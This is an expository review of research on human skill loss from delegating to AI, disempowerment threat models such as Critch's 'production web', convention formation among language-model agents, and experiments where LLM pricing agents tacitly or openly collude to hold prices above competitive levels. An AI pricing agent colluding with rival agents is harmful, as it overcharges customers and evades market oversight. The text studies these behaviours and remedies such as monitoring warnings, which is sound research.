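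In the first equation, skill grows through learning and declines through forgetting. People learn at a rate α, but only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − *D*. They learn faster if they already know something and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. People forget at a rate β, in proportion to how much they delegate.

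In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a rate γ, and when others delegate, at a rate δ. The factor 1 − *D* slows the growth as delegation nears 100%.

Suppose a shop owner has a pricing skill of 0.8 and an agent with a capability of 0.9. Because the agent is better, the owner delegates more and practises less. The owner's skill then falls, which widens the agent's advantage and leads the owner to delegate even more.

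The system can settle into two states. In the first, people keep their full skill and delegate nothing, which is stable as long as *K* is below 1. In the second, people delegate everything and have no skill left, which is stable for any value of *K*. Where a population ends up depends on where it starts.

These results follow from the model's assumptions that people learn only by doing, forget when they delegate and hand tasks to whatever does them better. Under those assumptions, total dependence has to be stable. The model leaves out anyone who practises a skill for its own sake, learns from watching the AI or works for an employer that pays for training. Park and colleagues also model people putting the time they save into a second skill. This raises total capability slightly while the AI is good at only one of the skills, but both skills collapse once the AI is good at both.

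#### The threshold near 0.85

In Park and colleagues' equations, the state of full skill stops being stable only at *K* = 1, when the AI matches the best a person can do. Their best-known claim is that human capability collapses once AI capability passes about 0.85, but that number does not appear in the equations.

The threshold of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation added. Everyone started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. Average final skill was above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but only 0.594 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.162 at *K* = 0.90. The threshold is the value of *K* at which average final skill falls most steeply. Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to chance variation, which pushes some people into dependence. When they changed the rates of learning, forgetting and social pressure, the threshold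 stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92.

The starting point matters more. Park and colleagues solved the equations for a population that began with a skill of 0.95 and delegated only 2% of its tasks, and found that it stayed close to full skill for every *K* below 1. So the threshold applies to a population that is already somewhat less skilled than the AI when the AI arrives.

To apply the threshold to real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI benchmark scores by expert scores. By this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, which would put society well past the threshold. But delegation in the model depends on how much better the AI is at the task a person is about to do. Medical and bar exam scores are a poor guide to how much better an AI would be than a person at pricing tents, for example, and Park and colleagues treat the ratios as upper bounds.

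#### Keeping a fifth of tasks unaided

Park and colleagues also tested a rule requiring people to do some tasks without AI. At *K* = 0.9, people who did 20% of tasks unaided ended with a skill of 0.305, compared with 0.159 without the rule. The abstract's "92% more capability" compares these two figures, but it is easy to misread as preserving 92% of people's capability. People started at about 0.8, so the rule prevented less than a quarter of the loss. It also left them below 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient. To reach that level, people had to do 40% of tasks unaided.

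Unreliable AI had a similar effect. Final skill was 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. The learning term directly implies that practice helps, but how much it helps depends on the rates that Park and colleagues chose.

#### Whether the loss is permanent

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. In their supplement, they estimate that going from no skill to half skill without the AI takes about 2,000 steps. This estimate, 1 ÷ (αε) with α at 0.05, ignores that learning speeds up as people improve. Solving the first equation gives about 92 steps. The main text gives 77.8, which matches a start from a skill of 0.01. If a step is a month, these last two figures put recovery at roughly six to eight years.

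Relearning is slow, but the loss of skill isn't permanent. Dependence lasts in this model because of the equation for delegation. People have no reason to start practising as long as the AI is available and better than they are, so they never begin the years of relearning. A firm worried about this would do better to protect some practice than to assume that a lost skill can never come back.

The evidence covers only part of the model. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate from four studies of skill loss, using one observation from each. One free number can always fit one observation, so these fits don't test the model. They also fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, and it followed the scores closely. But they used each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation, so the fit doesn't test the second equation, which drives the collapse.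 Internet adoption is also very different from handing work to an AI. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from the model, not an established fact.

### Competition

A retailer that keeps its human staff in good practice has to pay for them, a cost its rivals may avoid. Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, tells a story about this pressure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, software that helps managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they close deals faster, and they grow into a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. The goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can easily show that the companies are doing harm. The companies eventually use up resources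 that people need to live.

Critch tells three versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one version, and engineers do in another. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut down the web of automated companies, but the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them to survive.

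The outcome is the same each time because competitive pressure doesn't depend on who takes which step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. It can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. On this view, a single firm that stops using AI agents achieves little, but an agreement among all firms might work.

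The argument holds only if human oversight costs firms more than it saves them. If a human reviewer catches mistakes worth more than their salary, the firms that keep people will win. The speed of the change depends on how much faster firms without oversight grow. Suppose firms with human oversight have 90% of a market, and the others grow 5% a year faster. It would take about 90 years for the others to reach 90%. If they grow 20% faster, it takes about 24 years. Firms can also copy a rival's methods before losing customers to it, which would make the change much quicker.

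The theory is also incomplete, because competition explains why companies replace people with agents but not why the companies stop serving anyone. A company whose agents serve its owners can automate just as fully as one whose agents do not, so some further failure is needed to explain why companies stop serving people.

#### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work. Around 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have money, and most of them have it because someone needs their work.

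If AI does the work, the need for human workers goes away. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive or to listen to them. People could still vote and strike, but a strike would have no force if nobody needed the strikers' work. Kulveit and colleagues think that companies would also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, so a society could not count on the economy, politics or culture to correct the other two.

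They describe several pressures on firms. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that do not. Employing people involves payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, which mostly do not apply to AI systems. Firms and workers also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. Few people will train as buyers if the job looks likely to disappear, so the skill can run short before the agents are good enough to replace it. For the retailer, this would raise the cost of returning to human buyers even if no employee forgot anything.

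Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge how much this need for people matters, because nobody has seen a society without it. Their argument is also about whole economies, and agents that place one order in several thousand are nowhere near making human labour unnecessary.

### When checking does not pay

People who use agents can still check what the agents do. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues that they will often check too little, because the burden falls on whoever checks while others share the benefit. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not checking, whatever the others do, but all do worse if nobody checks than if everyone does.

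For example, suppose ten sellers' agents draw on the same catalogue of product data and add to it. Checking its own agent's entries costs a seller 3 and spares each of the ten sellers, including itself, errors worth 1, so the seller loses 2 by checking. If all ten check, each gains 10 and pays 3, for a net gain of 7. But a seller that then stops has a net gain of 9, because it saves 3 and loses only the 1 that its own checking brought it. Since this is true of every seller, they all stop checking.

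Hila also adapts Arthur's payoffs. The benefit of using AI when *n* people use it is *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort it takes to get them, and *r* is the gain from doing what others do. Quality eventually falls as use spreads, because unchecked errors build up and people get worse at spotting them. Suppose *C* is 2, each new user lowers *P* by 0.1, and *r* is 0.08. Each new user then lowers the benefit by 0.05 through worse results and raises it by 0.08 through popularity, so the total benefit grows by 0.03 even though the results get worse.

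Hila has no data. The dilemma also exists only where errors mainly harm other people. A shopper has good reason to check the basket, because if the agent buys the wrong tent, the shopper has to send it back. The catalogue is different because a bad entry mostly harms other sellers.

Hila thinks collapse is avoidable. Some people check because they want to understand the work, and if there are enough of them, they could keep standards up. Institutions could also require firms to record where their information came from, and punish those that don't. Even a market in which nobody checks may not last, because buyers may lose patience once errors are common and they cannot tell good products from bad.

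### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only the feedback that makes things worse, with people losing their jobs and influence but doing very little about it. People have often fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Agents are also unlikely to spread at the same speed everywhere, because the European Union has stricter rules than the United States and China's government has tighter control over its companies.

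This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect that people will succeed in reversing it. Jedlička acknowledges that the loom-breakers had little lasting effect, and also expects AI to create its own supporters, since workers and firms whose income comes from it will defend it. The governments in Critch's third version face a similar problem, as they cannot act because too many people would suffer. Resistance would have the best chance early, before many livelihoods depend on the agents and while going back is still easy.

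Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish delegating power from losing it permanently. They argue that delegation need not be permanent if people keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. A retailer can meet one of these conditions but not another. Its contract may let it cancel its pricing agent with a month's notice, but that right is of little use if nobody on its staff can set prices.

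## Laboratory experiments on conventions among language models

Researchers can test the theory of conventions more thoroughly on language models than on people, because they control everything an agent sees and can restart the same population as often as they like.

### Twenty-four agents choosing letters

Most later work builds on an experiment that Ashery and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They used a group of 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions, including both players' letters and points. In the prompt, the researchers described a game between two players and asked which letter Player 1 should pick to earn the most points. They didn't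 tell the agents that partners changed or that a group existed.

The agents therefore had no reason to aim for agreement across the group, yet groups of each of the four models reached it. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had settled on a shared letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents converged in a similar number of rounds, though a round contains more pairings in a larger group.

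Different runs ended on different letters, as expected if the choice is a convention. But when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the groups settled on A. The agents already preferred A before interacting, so this was closer to correlated behaviour than to a convention.

### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

Even without A in the list, the groups showed a collective bias towards some letters. To find the source of this bias, Ashery and colleagues reduced the game to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference. It chose M 48.7% of the time on its second move and 56.3% on its third, and all 40 groups ended on M.

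After one interaction, an agent nearly always picks whatever its partner just picked. If their letters matched, it keeps its letter 99.4% of the time, and if they didn't, it drops its letter 97.3% of the time. If agents always copied their last partner, a group split between two letters would never agree, because an agent using Q and an agent using M would swap letters when they met, leaving the number of agents using each letter unchanged. But from the third move, agents take both remembered interactions into account, and they don't treat the two letters equally.

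| The agent's first two interactions | Chance of choosing M, if "this letter" is M | Chance of choosing Q, if "this letter" is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on this letter twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Failed to match, then matched on this letter | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on the other letter, then met this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failed to match twice, meeting this letter the second time | 84.8% | 45.1% |

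An unbiased agent would have the same figure in both columns, but this one favours M in every row, most strongly after two failures. Each additional agent that uses M also makes the next match on M more likely, so the advantage grows. A developer who tested a single agent with an empty memory would see neither effect, which is why Ashery and colleagues want developers to test groups as well.

The bias was weaker in other models. Llama 2 groups settled on M in 36 of 40 runs and Claude groups in 26 of 40. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 8% of the time, so that result may be due to chance.

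### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues then gave every agent a memory in which everyone had always used the same letter, and added committed agents that always chose the other letter. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could switch the whole group to that letter.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
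|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 groups gave up M only when committed agents were a majority.

The 25% threshold for people comes from a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which a committed minority tried to change a name that a group had already adopted. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) places the threshold between 21% and 25% of the group. Claude's threshold is close to that range, but thresholds vary too much across models for a single figure to apply to AI agents in general. The figures are also rough, because Ashery and colleagues ran each test ten times, or only three times for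 Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory.

### Whether the models already knew the game

The training data of language models contains a great deal of social science, possibly including papers on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents might be repeating what that data says about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a choice that had worked. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

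Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation code contained a rule that cut an agent's list of names down to the last one that matched, which would make convergence trivial. The original team accepts that this rule is a standard part of the game. But the objection looks weaker because, in the two-letter data, agents that had just matched still occasionally chose the other letter, which they could not have done if the code had removed it.

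*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, June 2025) reports that when the models were asked whether they faced one opponent or a whole population, they always answered one opponent. A player who believed that and stuck to the first letter that worked would hinder agreement across the group, since different pairs match on different letters. The reply also points out that no one could predict the winning letter from a textbook, and that a model simply following the advice to repeat a successful choice would not give in to a committed minority, or abandon a working convention as Llama 3.1 did.

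Barrie and Törnberg show that the models recognized what kind of game they were playing, so the experiment can't show that language models would invent conventions without having been trained on text about them. The reply shows that recognizing the game does not explain the collective bias or the differences in critical mass. Neither side shows what agents would do in a game unlike anything in their training data. This gap matters less for markets than for social science, because commercial shopping agents are also trained on text about coordination, and a convention among them would have the same effects regardless of how they learned to form it.

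Bin Tareaf later examined the dispute using 12 small models that anyone can download. Whether a model could name the experiment did not predict how it behaved. Ten of the 12 formed conventions, but six of them seemed to do so instantly. Records were saved for five of those six, and in each the first 20 interactions were all matches. Every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to form a convention, though each still settled on the same name as before. The agreement had come largely from a preference built into every copy of a model, and otherwise from negotiation that the fixed list had hidden. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start.

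Some of Bin Tareaf's results were fragile. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, and in no runs when the same description appeared as a table. Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven models, and none of the estimates fell in the human range. Two groups switched at 20%, and five needed 30% or more.

### Newer models, and different models together

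Ashery and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, which their developers have since replaced several times. Each group in the experiments also used only one model, whereas agents from several companies interact in a real market.

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put models of different strengths in the same group. One group had eight agents each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. At the start, each agent's memory held 20 copies of a meaningless five-letter label specific to its model. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory, dropping the oldest one. They ran 108 such games in each of seven model families, including GPT-5 and Gemini. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's label least often. When the group had only two Claude models, the stronger model's label won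 81% of games. When three models of similar size from different families played, wins were split close to evenly, at 39%, 36% and 25%.

Their explanation is that a stronger model repeats the most common label in its memory more often than that label's share would suggest, which makes it a more consistent speaker. They describe the process with an equation from evolutionary game theory, in which *x*ₖ is the share of agents' answers that use label *k*, and *w*ₖ is a weight for the model that introduced it:

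*dx*ₖ/*dτ* = *x*ₖ(*w*ₖ*x*ₖ − Σ*w*ₗ*x*ₗ²)

A label spreads when its weighted share, *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, is above the group average, which is the sum at the end of the equation. For three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, the estimated weights were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from largest model to smallest. If each label starts with a third of the answers, the weighted shares are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the average is 1.02. The smallest model's label shrinks first, and the largest model's label then overtakes the middle one. The largest model won 78% of the games. The equation describes this pattern better than it explains it, because a label keeps its weight even when other models use it.

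If the result carries over to markets, the agents of people who pay for the strongest model would tend to set the customs that cheaper agents follow. But Minegishi and colleagues did not reward their agents for matching, so the agents may just have been continuing the pattern in their prompts. That would not be a convention in Lewis's sense, though it could look like one from outside.

In *KoAGE* (2026), mixed groups of agents built on four models coined Korean names for unfamiliar things. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash, proposed 25 of the 31 names that groups came to share. The agent that proposed the winning name spoke first in only eight sessions, so speaking first rarely explains their success. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) reports that an agent may see another model family's convention without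 adopting it. A market with several kinds of agent could therefore end up with several conventions.

### Larger groups and fixed partners

Running thousands of language models at once is expensive, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated them instead. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word in every state, then used those probabilities to simulate groups. When checked against groups of live models, the simulations agreed closely.

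Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a model's initial preference, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Four models started with nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen's QwQ and Microsoft's Phi-4 tended towards "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 tended towards "his". A market's conventions could therefore depend on which company supplies the agents, even if tests of single agents show no difference.

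The winning word also became more predictable as groups grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with separate large groups can therefore miss the effect of interaction.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a pattern as a norm, a term it also uses for conventions, only if similar groups can end up with different patterns. By that standard, the same word can be a norm in a small group but not in a large one, where chance no longer affects which word wins. But in some of Flint and colleagues' cases, the losing word would also have been stable if the group had started with it, so agents in those groups still use the winning word because the others do.

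*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a finding by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia that agents agree on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size, which depends on the model. Flint and colleagues note that those agents could see what the whole population was doing, while the agents in their own experiments knew only about their partners.

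In all these groups, any agent could be paired with any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same recorded probabilities to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks where each interacts only with its neighbours. On the sparsest networks, agreement took up to 12 times as long. When a committed minority tried to overturn a convention, its position in the network mattered even more. On a network of 10,000 agents with a few very well-connected hubs, the median critical mass was 3% if the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% if they were scattered at random and 35% if they had the fewest connections. In a market, the agents of a large marketplace would be hubs. For most of the models, experiments with random pairing also overstated how hard a convention is to overturn.

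### People and agents in one group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, paired people and agents at random for 40 rounds to describe the same abstract shape. After each round, both partners saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group when agents made up an eighth of the group, but 23% less alike when agents made up a third and 14.5% less alike when they made up half. When agents made up three-quarters, descriptions were slightly more alike than in the all-human group.

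By then people were adopting the agents' way of describing things. Groups with few agents tended to compare the shape to something familiar, with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with many agents listed triangles and squares. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. The agents had started out more alike than the people and changed less. Replacing them with a weaker model largely restored agreement. The benefit of having a few agents is the least certain result, because the experiment was small and the group that was one-eighth agents had only three of them.

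*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions, just not with each other* (2026) reports an experiment with pairs, and its results are less encouraging about pairing people with LLMs. If a shop deals with both people and agents, the two groups may develop separate habits.

### Norms and inherited practices

In these naming games, no newcomers join and agents cannot choose to punish one another, so testing for culture or norms takes other experiments.

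Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that comes close to testing culture. Twelve copies of a model played 12 rounds of a game in which each decided how much to give to another, following a one-sentence strategy it had written for itself. The higher-scoring half then survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores. Over ten generations, giving rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running GPT-4o. Runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

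*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) repeats Vallinder and Hughes's own caution that the rise in giving may not be due to culture. If Claude tends to write a slightly more generous strategy than the ones it reads, giving would rise over the generations even if the experimenters had picked the survivors at random. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison group without selection, which their experiment lacked.

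Agents punish one another, but their punishment does not always support the rule people would expect. In an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge also describe, agents learned to punish others for failing to punish cheats. But when the prompt made agents very bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with nearly every agent cheating and with agents punishing those who punished cheats. In human experiments, letting people pay to fine those who give little to a common pool raises contributions. Bin Tareaf found that the same option lowered final contributions in four of nine models, and that contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

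### From letters to markets

The letters in these experiments suit both players equally well. The same may be true of a format for offers, but a higher price is better for the seller and worse for the buyer, so the experiments are weak evidence about prices.

The researchers also told the agents what goals to pursue. Anagnou and Salge contrast this with a purchasing agent that is instructed to get a good deal and has also been trained to be helpful, including to the supplier's agent. Nobody has assigned a score to either goal, so the rules of the game are not enough to determine which convention would suit the agent.

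In some markets, participants do better by choosing differently from others, for example by avoiding a supplier that everyone else is about to use. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) tested such choices with 240 people and 240 player slots filled by GPT agents, in rooms of 20 players choosing between roads. Given the same warning, the agents tended to avoid the emptier road, leaving it to the people. Reacting alike helps copies of a model in games that reward matching, but it worked against them here.

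Real buyers and sellers also don't meet at random. They return to shops they know, compare several offers and walk away from bad ones. Agents that compare profiles through a protocol may not need to work out a convention.

Identical agents agree most easily because they respond to the same history in similar ways. Copies in a market would agree less easily if their owners gave them different instructions and notes.

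## Experiments with AI agents in simulated and staged markets

A high price that sellers settle on costs their customers money, unlike a letter in the naming games. Researchers can calculate how much by comparing that price with what the sellers would charge if they competed.

### How sellers keep prices high without an agreement

Most of the pricing experiments use the same simulated market. In its basic form, two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 per unit to supply. They set prices at the same time each round, and a fixed formula divides the customers between them. The cheaper seller gets more customers, and some people buy nothing if both prices are high. If each seller picks its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A company that owned both products would charge about $1.92, the monopoly price.

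With 100 potential customers, each seller earns $22.29 a round at the competitive price and $33.75 at the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price to $1.66 while its rival stays at the monopoly price of $1.92 earns $41.17 that round, $7.42 more than if it hadn't cut. But if the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the seller that cut earns $11.46 less in every later round. Cutting then pays only if the seller values a dollar in the next round at less than 39 cents today. If the rival notices only one cut in four, cutting pays for any seller that values a dollar in the next round at less than 72 cents today.

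Two patient sellers who can see each other's prices can sustain tacit collusion at $1.92, or at many prices between $1.47 and $1.92, because each expects the other to retaliate if it cuts its price.

Pricing programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how well each price has worked after each combination of past prices. It usually picks the price with the best record and sometimes tries another. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that Calvano and colleagues' programs reached prices above the competitive level, punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. Other economists dispute the interpretation, since similar prices can arise when programs explore too little to find out that a lower price would earn more. Q-learning is also slow.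 Calvano and colleagues counted a program as trained only when its preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds, far more practice than a shop could get with real customers.

### Language models as price-setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents running on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without prior practice or instructions to collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeats the experiment with a cheaper model and describes the original, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could see the last 100 rounds and its own notes, but not the formula for demand, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

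Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, with 21 runs each. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. In the first they added that it should not undermine profitability, and in the second that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but with the first, profits came close to those of a monopoly.

To test whether agents kept prices high because they expected punishment for cutting them, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and restarted the runs. The agents then charged more. But the actual punishment was mild. Under the prompt that produced higher prices, an agent whose rival had charged 10 cents less in one round charged only about 1 cent less in the next. The expectation of a price war may have kept prices up more than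 anything rivals did.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got weaker results. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second prompt, 29% ended above the competitive price. Whether this model colluded therefore depended largely on a sentence or two in the prompt, which a shop owner might write without thinking about rivals.

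### Copies as competitors

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how far collusion depends on the sellers being alike. Most of their agents were copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model. They set each agent's patience in its prompt, telling it to value the next round's profit either at 95% of this round's or at nothing. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

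| Sellers | Price | Rise above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two impatient copies | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient copies | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient copy | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two copies, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Three patient copies | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient copies | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient copies | $1.51 | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
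| A patient copy and a trained Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% |

Prices never settled with five copies or with the Q-learning program, so for those cases the table gives the lowest price in the final round, averaged over the runs.

The figures for three, four and five copies understate the collusion. Keppo and colleagues measured every rise from the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured from those prices, the rises are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Adding a fourth and a fifth seller weakened collusion, but even the cheapest of five copies charged well above the competitive price. Three copies colluded perfectly, charging $2.00, which is exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge in this market. They may also have settled on $2.00 because it is a round number.

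The unequal pairs are harder to interpret. Two patient copies priced 22% above the competitive level, two impatient copies priced at it, and a mixed pair priced 10% above it, which is close to the average of the other two. This shows that impatience lowers prices, but not that a difference in patience does. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, patient pairs priced 57% above the competitive level, impatient pairs 29% below it, and mixed pairs 36% above it, which is much higher than the average of the other two. The effect of unequal data is also uncertain, because Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair in which neither agent saw the other's prices.

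Sharing a model was not enough for strong collusion. The unequal pairs were also copies, but they colluded less than copies with the same instructions and data. An identical model was not necessary either. The larger and the smaller model reached almost the same price as two copies, though they took 458 rounds instead of 195. However, those two models are closely related because their makers trained both to imitate the same parent model, so models from different companies provide a better test.

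### Markets that mix models

Lee ran that test in September 2026 with the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in the same kind of market, with 20 runs of each combination. The table shows the sellers' average profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Where the row and column show the same model, all four sellers used it. Otherwise, two sellers used each model.

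| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| GPT | | | | −0.15 |

Despite GPT's low scores, four GPT sellers charged 2.62 on average, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away. Their prices also kept drifting, and two GPT sellers were enough to stop most markets from settling.

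Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Collusion averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets, compared with 0.40 in markets where every seller used the same model, a difference small enough to be chance. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive, at 0.02. Either the variety of models or the GPT seller's unstable behavior may explain this. Lee did not run a market with only the other three models, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

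The experiment also helps to separate conventions from correlated behaviour. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. They had no history to respond to, so these opening choices came from the models' weights. Where the sellers settled depended on which models they were selling alongside, as it should if they were following a convention. Claude sellers settled at about 1.91 among copies of themselves, 2.07 alongside Gemini and 1.59 alongside DeepSeek.

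Expected punishment explains less of the sellers' behavior once prices had settled, though. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this by pricing about six cents below Gemini and earned more. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. By the market's formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about sixteen times as much in that round, and five times as much even if the others had followed immediately. In their notes, the sellers called the situation a stable cooperative equilibrium. It was not a convention in Lewis's sense, since each seller would have earned more by breaking with the others.

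Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms chose how much of two products to make, and each largely specialized in the product it could make more cheaply. Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a simulated auction with an optional chat channel, where models from every major developer agreed on minimum prices.

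### Remedies for collusion

Garra tested three remedies on a pair of DeepSeek agents, running each remedy seven times with the prompt that had produced the higher prices. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the agents scored 0.57 without a remedy. Warning them that someone was monitoring the market lowered the score to 0.24, and charging them damages lowered it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that picked random prices around $1.47 lowered it to −0.37, below the competitive level for that market.

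The damages worked even though the agents didn't know about them. In each round, a program estimated the probability that a regulator would detect the overcharging, multiplied it by the overcharges so far, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The agents saw only that high prices were no longer profitable. The program could calculate the overcharges because it had the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

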